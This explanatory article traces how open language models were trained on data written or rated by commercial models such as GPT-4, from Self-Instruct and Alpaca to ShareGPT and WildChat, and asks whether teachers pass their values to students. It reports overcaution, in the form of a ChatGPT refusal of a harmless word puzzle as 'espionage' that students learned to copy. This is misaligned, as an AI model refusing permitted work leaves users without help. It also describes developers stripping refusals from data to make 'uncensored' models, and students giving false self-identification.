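# Open training datasets written or labelled by frontier models, and the values they pass on

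## How open models are trained after pretraining, and where a frontier model enters

Developers of open language models publish the trained weights, so anyone can download a model, run it and train it further. For the last stage of training, OpenAI paid people to write example answers and to compare answers. Since 2023, many open developers have saved money by using a few commercial models, chiefly OpenAI's own, to do this work instead. This practice is called distillation. The commercial model is the teacher, and the open model that learns from its output is the student. The teacher is usually a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, such as GPT-4 in 2023, and outsiders can usually reach it only through a paid service. Its answers on subjects such as abortion or immigration also contain a position, or a refusal to take one, and a student that learns to reproduce the answers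 may learn the position too.

### From base model to assistant

Training begins with pretraining, in which a developer trains a neural network to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model encodes a great deal of knowledge, but it only continues text, so it may continue a request instead of answering it. According to Fortune (2022), a user who asked GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old might well get back more requests like it. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, and got three more story prompts. A base model can likewise continue a speech for or against immigration, depending on the text that came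 before.

Post-training is everything a developer does after pretraining to turn a base model into an assistant. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI set out the recipe that became standard. They hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to requests, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 requests paired with such answers. The contractors also ranked four to nine answers to each request in another set of about 33,000, and the team trained a second model to predict the rankings. Finally, the team used 31,000 requests with no human labels to train the assistant to score well with that second model. The contractors preferred the answers of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, even when InstructGPT had only 1.3 billion.

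This training used little computation compared with pretraining. The largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days, against 3,640 for GPT-3. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the process as "unlocking" abilities GPT-3 already had, since such a small amount of training can teach a model little that is new. If that is right, a student model in post-training should mostly learn from its teacher how to answer, including what positions to take on contested questions.

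### What the training rewards

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses an instruction dataset, a collection of requests paired with answers to imitate. Write $x$ for a request, $y$ for its answer, $\mathcal{D}$ for the dataset and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to that answer. Training makes the following loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

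SFT therefore trains the model to reproduce the answer in the dataset token by token. Every token has the same weight, whether it is part of a date, a courteous opening or a remark that immigration helps the economy. The loss does not depend on whether the answer is true or fair.

Preference optimization uses comparisons instead. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out, people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an expert answer themselves. A preference dataset records, for each request, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. To learn from such choices a developer needs some account of how they come about, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score $r$, and that the probability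 of one answer beating another depends on their two scores, $r_1$ and $r_2$:

$$P(\text{first beats second}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores one point higher than the other wins 73% of comparisons, and one that scores two points higher wins 88%. Fitting a model to this formula trains it to score the answer the annotator picked above the one they rejected.

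That fitted model is a reward model. Developers usually build it from the SFT model, with a new final layer that outputs a single number, and train it to minimize $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ across the dataset. It then stands in for the annotators, on answers they never saw. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the assistant to raise the scores. A penalty of strength $\beta$ holds the assistant close to its starting point, the SFT model, which serves as the reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

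$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The KL term measures how far the assistant's probabilities have moved from those of the reference.

Rafailov and colleagues showed that a developer can leave out the separate reward model. The objective above has a known best solution: take each answer's probability under the reference, multiply it by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that for $r$ gives the score of an answer as $\beta \log (\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that is the same for every answer to the request. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two scores, so the common term drops out. Write $s_\theta(y)$ for the part of the score that is left, $\beta \log (\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for the answer $y$. The result is a loss on the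 assistant itself, averaged over all the pairs in the dataset, and training to reduce it is direct preference optimization (DPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)\big)\big]$$

DPO trains the model to raise the probability of the chosen answer, relative to the reference model, by more than that of the rejected one. It gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Because the update raises one answer and lowers the other, it should have little effect on features that both share. For example, if both answers take the same side on immigration, the pair should do little to change which side the model takes.

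These formulas contain no term for values, but annotators' habits can still affect how the model answers. When Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, its answer was that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. They suspected that their instruction to reward epistemic humility may have led contractors to favour answers that hedge, and that the reward model learned this preference. They did not test this explanation.

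### Why open developers turned to commercial models

To save money, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons, although their contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Open developers could afford even less human annotation. In *ULTRAFEEDBACK*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) observed that leading companies had widely adopted learning from feedback while open-source models scarcely used it. They named data as the first obstacle, because money, time and knowledge all limit what human annotators can produce. They therefore built UltraFeedback, a preference dataset labelled by GPT-4 instead of human annotators.

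The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) puts the price of one human preference at between $1 and more than $10, and the price of one from an AI model at less than a cent. At those prices, 60,000 comparisons cost at least $60,000 from people and under $600 from a model. The prices are from after 2023, but the gap is so wide that the savings in 2023 would have been large even if prices then were quite different. Lambert's *Lecture 7* adds that cheap synthetic data let people who couldn't afford human data enter the field, and that the method worked only once GPT-4-class models had arrived. Some developers had used weaker models anyway, as with Alpaca, a 2023 instruction dataset whose answers came from an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003.

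As a rule of thumb, preference data from models are less noisy than human preference data but more biased, according to Manning's *Synthetic Data*, the publisher's summary of a chapter in Lambert's book. Forty people make different mistakes, some of which cancel out, whereas a single model with a slight bias brings the same bias to all 60,000 labels.

"Low bias" perhaps overstates the neutrality of the human data. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, that the contractors followed instructions written at OpenAI, and that the requests came largely from OpenAI's customers. They wrote that InstructGPT reflected the preferences of those particular people and not any broader "human values". An open developer who replaced contractors with GPT-4 was therefore replacing a panel that was hardly neutral with a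 model trained through a similar process, at a company whose instructions to annotators the developer had no part in writing.

### One request at four points of entry

A frontier model can write requests such as "Should immigration be reduced?", write and rate the answers, and evaluate the student model after training.

People or a model must first decide which questions to include in the dataset and how to word them. A teacher model that generates thousands of requests may produce recipes, summaries and arithmetic but hardly anything about immigration, so the student model gets little or no direct training on that subject. Wording also matters. "Should immigration be reduced?" invites a verdict, "What are the benefits of immigration?" presupposes that there are some, and "How has immigration changed since 1990?" can be answered without an opinion. InstructGPT's requests came from customers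 and contractors. When a frontier model writes the requests instead, their topics and wording depend on what that model tends to generate as a typical request.

Any explicit position appears in the answer. The teacher may answer yes and cite pressure on housing, answer no and cite labour shortages, present both cases without choosing, or decline to discuss politics. SFT then trains the student to reproduce whichever response the teacher wrote. Even an answer that covers both sides reflects choices about which arguments to include and which to put first.

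An AI annotator is a frontier model that rates answers for use as training data. Suppose it receives two answers, a crisp argument for lower immigration and a careful survey that reaches no conclusion. Its rating criteria may not mention politics. UltraFeedback's are instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. But the annotator still has to judge whether a direct verdict is more helpful than a survey, whether a disputed claim about wages is truthful, and how much confidence the evidence allows. OpenAI's contractors had separate yes-or-no boxes for answers that express an opinion or a moral judgment. An overall score doesn't record those features separately, and preference optimization trains the student toward the higher-scoring answers. Cui and colleagues remark that preference data, at sufficient scale, reflect "the intrinsic values of the annotators".

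After training, an AI evaluator may compare the student's answer on immigration with another model's and pick the better one. (Annotators and evaluators are both called "AI judges".) The verdict doesn't change the student's weights, but it can determine which version of the student a developer releases and lead other developers to adopt datasets whose models scored well. Where the annotator and the evaluator are the same commercial model, its preference for the survey over the crisp argument affects both the student's training and its evaluation.

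### Values, style and capability

Testing whether values pass from teacher to student requires a measure of values that excludes everything else a student might pick up. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes factual questions, such as what the current immigration rate is, from questions that call for a normative judgment, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" It puts many normative questions to a model and sorts the answers by stance. The model's value profile is how often it supports, opposes or stays neutral on each of a set of contested topics. If two in ten answers on immigration favour it, one opposes it and seven take no side, the profile on that topic is 20% support, 10% oppose and 70% neutral. Support means support for immigration, so a "yes" to a question asking whether to reduce it counts as opposition. Sorting the answers in a dataset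 the same way gives the dataset's value profile. The measure covers what a model writes, not whether anything like conviction lies behind it.

Style is the length, tone, formatting and politeness of an answer. Two answers can both defend immigration, one in a blunt sentence and the other in six bulleted paragraphs with a cheerful closing line. Capability is what a model can do, such as solve a physics problem or recall a date. Ordinary benchmarks measure it. Style and capability can both change without a change in values, and the reverse is also true. Bhatia and colleagues found that in two widely used preference datasets, the two answers in most pairs differ far more in wording, length or tone than in stance. They also found that fine-tuning models on instruction datasets shifted the models' stances without lowering their scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

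Style and values are not always easy to separate. InstructGPT's hedging about the pumpkin is a matter of style, but the same habit applied to immigration produces an answer that takes no side, which counts as neutral in the value profile. A student model could therefore seem to have learned a political position from its teacher when it learned only a habit of caution.

The question of inheritance is whether a student model acquires a developer's values when that developer's model is used to write the requests and answers, rate them and evaluate the result. The answer is yes only if training moves the student's value profile toward the teacher's, and further than similar data from another source would have moved it. Better manners or higher test scores would not count. Nor would a resemblance between the two finished models alone, since both may have been pretrained on much of the same web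 text. "That developer's values" is shorthand for the profile displayed in the teacher's output, which is all the student can receive, whether or not the developer intended it.

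## Requests and answers written by a frontier model

GPT-3 tended to answer a request with more requests, which turned out to be useful for building instruction datasets. These datasets need thousands of varied requests, which people are slow to think up, but a base model shown a numbered list of tasks will continue the list. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) built an algorithm on this tendency. Stanford's Alpaca project soon adapted the algorithm, replacing the base model with a commercial assistant.

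### Self-Instruct, step by step

Wang and labmates at the University of Washington began by writing 175 tasks by hand. Each of these seeds consists of a request, an answer and, where the request needs one, an input such as a paragraph to summarize. The seeds go into a pool, and then a loop begins:

1. A program draws eight requests from the pool, six of them written by people and two by GPT-3 in earlier rounds. It lists them in a prompt under the heading "Come up with a series of tasks" and ends with "Task 9:" and a blank. GPT-3 continues the list.
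2. GPT-3 sorts the new requests into classification tasks, which have a small fixed set of possible answers (spam or not spam, for instance), and all others.
3. GPT-3 writes an input, if the request needs one, and then an answer. For classification tasks it picks the answer first and writes an input to match, because in the usual order its inputs were lopsided. For a task about detecting grammatical errors, it mostly wrote sentences without any.
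4. The program discards any new request that is too similar to one already in the pool, along with requests that mention images or graphs. The rest join the pool.

The similarity filter uses ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap in wording. It finds the longest sequence of words that two requests share in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has $L$ words and the requests have $m$ and $n$, the usual form of the score is

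$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2L}{m+n}$$

A new request must score below 0.7 for similarity against every request in the pool. "Should immigration be reduced?" and "Should taxes be reduced?" share three of their four words and score 0.75, so the filter would reject whichever came second. "What are the benefits of immigration?" would pass alongside either. The filter is meant to keep the dataset varied, but it readily rejects short questions that share a form, even when their topics differ, and people often ask about politics in short questions like these.

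Wang and colleagues used GPT-3 to generate 52,445 requests and 82,439 examples, for about $600 in fees to OpenAI. One of them checked 200 examples and found that 92% of the requests made sense but only 58% of the answers were acceptable. After they fine-tuned GPT-3 on this output, its score on a benchmark of 119 unfamiliar tasks rose from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 of an early InstructGPT. GPT-3 probably learned mostly the form of an answer, since it had no better source of knowledge than itself and nearly half its training examples had something wrong with them.

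In this first experiment the teacher and the student were the same model, GPT-3. Wang and colleagues also tried distillation from a more capable model. They had text-davinci-003, OpenAI's best general-purpose model at the time, rewrite all the answers, and GPT-3 did about 10% better when trained on the rewritten answers.

### One seed, followed through

One seed is a request for an email to a recruiter that turns down a job offer and gives a reason. The human-written answer opens "Hi [Recruiter]," and declines politely. Wang and colleagues included this seed in the fixed set of examples they gave GPT-3 whenever it wrote an answer to a non-classification task.

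Among the requests GPT-3 generated was one to email a friend and ask for advice about a situation. The new request has 19 words and the seed has 15, and they share only "an", "email" and "to" in the same order. The score is 6/34, or 0.18, so this seed didn't rule out the new request. GPT-3 then invented a situation in which a programmer is close to a deadline and has a manager who wants them to work late every day that week. The email it wrote opens with "Hi [Friend]," then says the programmer can't stay late because of "other commitments" and asks what to do. Wang and colleagues marked the request, the input and the answer as valid, and the example went into the dataset.

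The request doesn't mention overtime, but the finished example contains a mild attitude towards it. An email from a programmer who was happy to stay late would have met the request just as well. A student model trained on this example learns the attitude as well as the greeting.

The fine-tuned model may have learned to reuse the greeting. When evaluators later asked it for a ticket in Jira, a work-tracking program, about a new employee's arrival, it wrote an email that began "Hi [Manager],", and they gave it the lowest grade. The seed is a likely cause, but GPT-3 must also have seen many such templates on the web.

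### Alpaca

In March 2023, *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues) used the same 175 seed tasks, with text-davinci-003 as the teacher. Wang and colleagues had generated their main dataset with a model that had only been pretrained. OpenAI had already post-trained text-davinci-003, so the preferences of OpenAI's contractors could now reach an open model through the answers.

The procedure was also simpler. In the code that Stanford's tatsu-lab published, each prompt contains three seeds, and the teacher continues the list with complete examples, writing the request, input and answer together. The code still applies the 0.7 filter, but it never adds generated requests to later prompts, which limits how far the dataset can drift from the seeds.

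Taori and colleagues had text-davinci-003 write 52,000 examples, which cost less than $500. They then fine-tuned Meta's smallest LLaMA base model, which has 7 billion parameters, on these examples to make Alpaca. The training took three hours on eight processors and cost less than $100. Five of the researchers compared the two models' answers without knowing which was which. They preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times.

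That result surprised Taori and colleagues and made the method famous, but it is weak evidence that the two models were equally good. With 179 comparisons, a true win rate between about 43% and 58% would fit. The test requests were everyday ones, such as emails and social media posts, where fluency counts for a lot. The researchers warned that Alpaca seemed to make things up more often than its teacher, and gave an example where it wrongly named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania. They also noticed that its answers were short, like those of text-davinci-003 and unlike ChatGPT's.

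### Where judgments enter

Computer scientists at one American university wrote the seeds and so made the first judgments. In one example in the prompts, the task is to decide whether the speaker of a political opinion is a Democrat or a Republican, with wider access to health care paired with Democrats and lower taxes with Republicans. A prompt dataset on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data, includes a seed in which the task is to complete a sentence about who is better at math with a "counterstereotype". Neither example is outrageous, but both assume a particular country's politics or a particular view of what a good answer should do.

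Those Hugging Face prompts are a variant of Alpaca's and contain eight rules for a good request. The teacher should vary its verbs, write in English, keep to a sentence or two, and avoid tasks that a language model can't perform. No rule concerns balance or contested subjects. Alpaca's filter drops every request that contains the word "music", "map" or "video", but its word list has no political terms. The number of questions about abortion or immigration therefore depended mainly on how often text-davinci-003 happened to write them.

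When the teacher model does write a moral question, it also writes the answer. In the Self-Instruct data, GPT-3 wrote a question about whether it is ethical to use a new technology that could harm others. It gave self-driving cars as the example and answered yes, because they would prevent more deaths than they caused. Many people would accept that argument, but others would object that it leaves out who bears the risk and whether they agreed to it. Wang and colleagues listed the example as faulty because of a problem with its input, but they marked the answer as valid.

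"Self-Instruct" warns that repeatedly training a model on its own output might amplify stereotypes, and suggests that the unbalanced labels in its classification examples reflected biases GPT-3 already had. Alpaca's announcement also lists stereotypes among the model's faults, but gives no count of the positions expressed in the data. Bhatia and colleagues measured Alpaca's value profile two years later.

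### What the successors changed

The smallest change to Alpaca was to keep its requests and replace the answers, which Peng, Li and colleagues (2023) did using GPT-4 in *Instruction Tuning with GPT-4*. Mozilla's page *Alpaca-gpt4* confirms that only the answers differ in the 52,000 English examples. A copy of the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms reports that a LLaMA model trained on GPT-4's answers was substantially more helpful than one trained on the older model's answers. Because the requests are the same, any difference between two such models must come from the answers or from chance in training. This would also have been a good way to test for inherited values, but the reported comparison covers only the quality of the answers, not their stance.

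*WizardLM* (2023) introduced Evol-Instruct, a method in which ChatGPT rewrites each of Alpaca's 52,000 requests over four rounds. In each round, a program picks one of six operations at random. Five make the request harder, for example by adding a constraint or requiring more steps of reasoning, and the sixth replaces it with a rarer request from the same domain. ChatGPT then answers the rewritten requests, bringing the dataset to 250,000 examples. On the hardest test requests, human annotators preferred the student model's answers 42.9% of the time and ChatGPT's 35.0% of the time, although ChatGPT won overall.

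Making a request harder can also make it less neutral. One more constraint could turn "Should immigration be reduced?" into "Should a country with a housing shortage reduce immigration?", which already suggests an argument for one side. The WizardLM team also discarded a rewritten request if ChatGPT's answer was under 80 words and contained "sorry", which they took as a sign that the rewriting had failed. They wanted to remove questions too hard for ChatGPT, but the same rule removes brief refusals while keeping long answers that set out both sides and decline to choose. Models that learn from this dataset would therefore be trained on fewer flat refusals than ChatGPT's users saw, but just as many of these long, balanced answers.

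Mukherjee, Mitra and colleagues (2023), in *Orca*, took 5 million requests from FLAN-v2, a large public collection of language tasks, and collected answers from ChatGPT for all of them and from GPT-4 for 1 million. Most requests came with one of 15 standing instructions, such as to justify each step or "Think like you are answering to a five year old", and the rest came with none. They aimed to teach a 13-billion-parameter student model how GPT-4 reaches an answer as well as what the answer is. On a moral question, explanations of this kind would also show the student which considerations the teacher model gives as reasons, which a bare yes or no would not.

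UltraChat went furthest in replacing people with a model. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations*, used one copy of ChatGPT as the user and another as the assistant to produce nearly 1.5 million conversations. For one part of the dataset, ChatGPT named 30 broad topics and 30 to 50 subtopics for each. It then wrote ten questions per subtopic and ten more from each of those, which makes roughly 100,000 to 165,000 questions, all within the 30 topics it chose. Other questions were based on 10,000 things that Wikipedia mentions often, and further requests were based on passages of web text.

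ChatGPT played the user poorly at first and kept reverting to the role of assistant, so Ding and colleagues gave it personalities to adopt. They also deleted its excessive thanks. A real user may dispute an answer about immigration or reject the way it frames the question. A simulated user with the same training as the assistant probably does so less often, leaving the assistant's first framing unchallenged for the whole conversation. ChatGPT also did the evaluation. It gave the model trained on its conversations 9.02 out of 10 and the best rival, Vicuna, 8.96, a gap far smaller than the variation between individual answers.

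OpenHermes, released in 2023 by a developer known as Teknium, mainly combined existing datasets written mostly by GPT-4, including the GPT-4 version of Alpaca and a WizardLM dataset. A later version had about a million examples. Teknium filtered out refusals and "As an AI" disclaimers. Such disclaimers often take the place of an opinion, so removing them can change the values a dataset expresses even if nobody writes new opinions.

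### What students copied in 2023

By May 2023 many people believed open models had almost caught up with ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at Berkeley tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned base models of 1.5, 7 and 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, most of it from conversations users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared the fine-tuned models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 requests, without knowing which was which. They rated roughly 70% of the best fine-tuned model's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

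On benchmarks of general knowledge, factual recall and programming, however, the students did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse. The table shows some measures of style alongside the score on Natural Questions, a test of factual recall. In the first two rows, the ChatGPT column shows how closely two of ChatGPT's own answers to the same request agree, which is about as close as any imitator could come.

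| Measure | LLaMA before training | After training on ChatGPT's answers | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |
| Natural Questions score (13 billion parameters) | 20 | 15 | 31 |

After training, the student model sounded like ChatGPT but had slightly less knowledge than before. When asked about a reinforcement learning technique, it produced an overview, a list of differences and a summary, much as ChatGPT had, but the content was wrong throughout. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that crowd workers without expert knowledge had mistaken the style for correct content. GPT-4 rated the student models much as the crowd workers had.

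Imitating ChatGPT on a narrow task worked better. The team had ChatGPT write 6,000 short factual questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions. A student trained only on these raised its score from 20 to 27, closing almost two-thirds of the gap with ChatGPT. They argued that matching ChatGPT broadly would take either a much better base model or an enormous, far more varied dataset.

Mukherjee and colleagues built Orca as a direct reply to Gudibande and colleagues, and agreed with them that earlier student models had copied style without reasoning. Vicuna, a LLaMA model trained on users' conversations with ChatGPT, reached 92% of ChatGPT's quality when GPT-4 judged its answers. But it reached only 64% of ChatGPT's score on professional and academic exams, and 48% on Big-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Orca more than doubled Vicuna's score on Big-Bench Hard and matched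 ChatGPT's. It did so with millions of varied examples, close to what Gudibande and colleagues had said would be necessary.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them containing long chains of reasoning from its model R1. A student with 7 billion parameters solved more than half the problems on the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics contest. Its base model already had extensive training in mathematics, which supports the Berkeley team's view that the base matters. But the 2023 finding that students pick up a teacher's style without its abilities no longer holds in general.

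Neither group measured values, so neither result shows what happens to them. There is some reason to expect values to transfer as style does, because a student can learn to favour one side on immigration without new knowledge, which it would need to recall a date its base model never learned. Gudibande and colleagues also found that their students wrote less toxic text and declined questionable requests much as ChatGPT does, which they described as inheriting ChatGPT's "safety and toxicity" style.

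On Natural Questions, however, the student improved only when its training data were full of factual questions. If positions on contested topics are learned the same way, a dataset with few questions about those topics would pass on little of the teacher's leanings, however strong they were. A list or a confident tone, by contrast, can appear in an answer on any subject, so the student learns it from almost every example. Gudibande and colleagues did not train students on another assistant's answers for comparison, so any cautious teacher might have produced even the refusals that the students copied.

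## Conversations with ChatGPT that users shared

A commercial model wrote both the requests and the answers in Alpaca. Other instruction datasets take their requests from people who were using ChatGPT for their own purposes. They decided what to ask, how to word it and whether to argue with the reply. But ChatGPT wrote every answer, so any position in the answers is ChatGPT's.

### ShareGPT

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, users had to post screenshots to share a conversation. That December, the developers Steven Tey and Dom Eccleston released ShareGPT, a browser extension that turned a conversation into a public link. Tey invited people to share their "wildest" conversations. *New ShareGPT Tool Turns ChatGPT Conversations into Sharable Links* reported more than 4,500 uses in the first few days, and the Chrome Web Store's *ShareGPT* page later listed 40,000 users.

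Developers downloaded conversations in bulk through ShareGPT's API, an interface that let programs fetch data. One such copy holds about 90,000 conversations from before the API closed, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ShareGPT90K*. Users had chosen to publish links to their conversations, but that doesn't mean they agreed to let strangers train a model on them.

Users also chose which conversations to publish, and so which of ChatGPT's answers entered the dataset. Someone who asked about immigration and got a bland survey of both sides had little reason to share it, while a funny or startling reply was worth sharing. ShareGPT may therefore not be representative of what ChatGPT usually wrote.

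### Training Vicuna

In March 2023 the Vicuna Team (2023), mostly students at Berkeley and other American universities, fine-tuned LLaMA on about 70,000 ShareGPT conversations. They converted the web pages back into plain text with simple formatting marks, removed some inappropriate or low-quality conversations, and cut long ones into pieces of at most 2,048 tokens. Training cost about $140 for the 7-billion-parameter model and $300 for the 13-billion-parameter one. The conversations were free, whereas Taori and colleagues had paid OpenAI for Alpaca's data.

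A conversation contains the user's words as well as ChatGPT's, so the team had to decide which of them Vicuna should learn to write. They computed the loss only on ChatGPT's turns. If $w_t$ is the token at position $t$ in a conversation, the loss for that conversation is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{ChatGPT's turns}} \log \pi_\theta(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Training uses the user's messages only as context for predicting ChatGPT's replies. If a user argues that immigration is too high and ChatGPT replies with counterarguments, Vicuna learns to write the counterarguments and not the user's case. It also learns how ChatGPT responds to a user who has already taken a side, whether by agreeing, softening its answer or keeping its position. Alpaca's examples couldn't teach this, because each has only one request and one answer.

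The team announced that Vicuna had more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality. To get this figure, they had GPT-4 write 80 questions in eight categories, such as role play and coding, and score pairs of answers out of ten. Vicuna's scores totalled 638, or 92% of ChatGPT's 693. The team called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific", and the percentage makes Vicuna look closer to ChatGPT than it was. Even LLaMA, with no fine-tuning, scored 513 against Vicuna, which is 74% of ChatGPT's total. Vicuna's total ranged from 638 against ChatGPT to 704 against Alpaca, so a score depended partly on the rival answer. GPT-4 rated helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail, none of which shows whether Vicuna took the same positions as ChatGPT.

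The Vicuna Team didn't release their cleaned copy of ShareGPT, but other copies circulated, and Cui and colleagues took some of UltraFeedback's requests from ShareGPT.

### WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M

Two later projects collected conversations by running free chat services. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) offered the public two chatbots, one running on GPT-3.5-Turbo and the other on GPT-4. Visitors needed no account, but they had to accept an agreement about the collection, use and sharing of their data, and then confirm that they accepted it. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), several of whom had built Vicuna, collected *LMSYS-Chat-1M* from the Vicuna demo and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors can compare two anonymous models. Their visitors consented by accepting the site's terms of use.

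| | ShareGPT | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 94,145 | 1,039,785 | 1,000,000 |
| Period | From December 2022 | April 2023 to May 2024 | April to August 2023 |
| What users agreed to | Publishing a link | An explicit agreement, confirmed twice | Terms of use |
| Which models answered | ChatGPT | GPT-3.5-Turbo (76%), GPT-4 (24%) | 25 models, Vicuna-13B most often (49%) |
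| Share of turns in English | 92% | 53% | 78% |
| Average request, in tokens | 94 | 296 | 70 |
| Requests flagged by OpenAI's moderation tool | 0.16% | 6.05% | 3.08% |

Alpaca's requests, which text-davinci-003 wrote, average 20 tokens, and the moderation tool flagged 0.01% of them. Real users write longer and ruder requests. ShareGPT's rate of flagged requests is low, probably in part because people are reluctant to publish their worst conversations.

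WildChat's answers all come from OpenAI's models, which changed while the dataset was being collected. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of toxic answers fell sharply after OpenAI updated its models on June 27, 2023. A model trained on the whole dataset would learn a mixture of ChatGPT's behaviour before and after the update. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on conversations up to July 2023, and it slightly outscored Vicuna when GPT-4 graded both (6.35 against 6.13 out of 10). Bhatia and colleagues later used WildChat to test how supervised fine-tuning changes a model's stances. A larger release runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in its later traffic and used only conversations from before September 2024.

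Commercial models wrote few of the answers in LMSYS-Chat-1M. GPT-4 answered 7,304 conversations, while Vicuna-13B, the site's default, answered 490,712. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 45,000 conversations with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and it scored 6.03 out of 10 on a benchmark graded by GPT-4, close to Vicuna's 6.17. Another copy, trained on 39,000 conversations with open models that visitors had voted for, scored 5.86. No commercial model wrote any of the answers in that second set, but ChatGPT may have influenced them indirectly, because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers and probably wrote many of those in the set.

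### Refusals, and the attempts to remove them

ChatGPT's answers contain stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", often at the start of a refusal, and models trained on these answers learned to write the phrases too. In *Uncensored Models*, the developer Eric Hartford explained that a model trained on refusals learns when to refuse and how to word the refusal. He also wrote that ChatGPT has a "liberal and progressive political bias" and passes it on, but he offered no measurements.

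One of Hartford's examples comes from the WizardLM dataset. A user asked ChatGPT to imagine being a spy and hide "MEET ME TONIGHT" in the last letters of some quotes about success. ChatGPT declined to assist with "illegal or unethical activities, including espionage". A student model trained on this example learns to refuse a word puzzle. The WizardLM team's own filter missed this refusal, which doesn't contain the word "sorry".

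Some developers responded by deleting refusals and training again. In *sharegpt dataset* on Hugging Face, winglian asked for a model trained on a version of ShareGPT with fewer "as an AI model" responses. Hartford adapted an existing script for cleaning Vicuna's data, ran it on WizardLM's data, and fine-tuned LLaMA on what remained. Developers called such datasets "unfiltered", although removing refusals was an additional filtering step.

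Willison's *Comparing two training datasets using sqlite-utils* examines what Hartford's script removed. The script drops any example whose answer contains a string from a long list, including "I'm sorry,", "I cannot assist", "respectful" and "morally". In one deleted example, the user asked for the most frequent digit in a text but forgot to include the text. ChatGPT apologized and asked for it, which was a good answer.

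Hartford also wanted to remove "biased answers", but matching a list of strings can't identify an answer's stance. The script would delete both an answer saying that rich countries are morally obliged to accept refugees and one saying that they are morally free to turn refugees away. It would keep an argument that immigration raises economic growth, provided the argument avoided the listed words. A reader commented that removing bias this way might introduce Hartford's own. Training on the filtered data should make a student model refuse and moralize less, but the dataset still contains any opinion that ChatGPT expressed without using the listed words.

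### Students that give another model's name

The Vicuna Team warned that Vicuna might not identify itself accurately. This is probably because ChatGPT's refusals sometimes begin "As an AI developed by OpenAI", and SFT trains a student model to reproduce the whole response, including OpenAI's name.

Researchers call this identity confusion. In *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) asked each of 27 models up to 77 questions about identity, and seven models (26%) gave at least one wrong answer. Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, was not among the seven, although it had earlier appeared to name OpenAI as its developer. iFlytek had denied copying ChatGPT and blamed common training data that contained links to OpenAI.

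Two informal surveys in 2026 found that many models still misidentified themselves, though most did so rarely. In *Some models don't identify with their official name*, more than a third of 102 models gave another model's name at least once. *Who do LLMs self identify as* covered 190 models and eight languages. About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once, but only 8% of all answers were wrong, and the median model was wrong less than 1% of the time. Most wrong answers named ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude.

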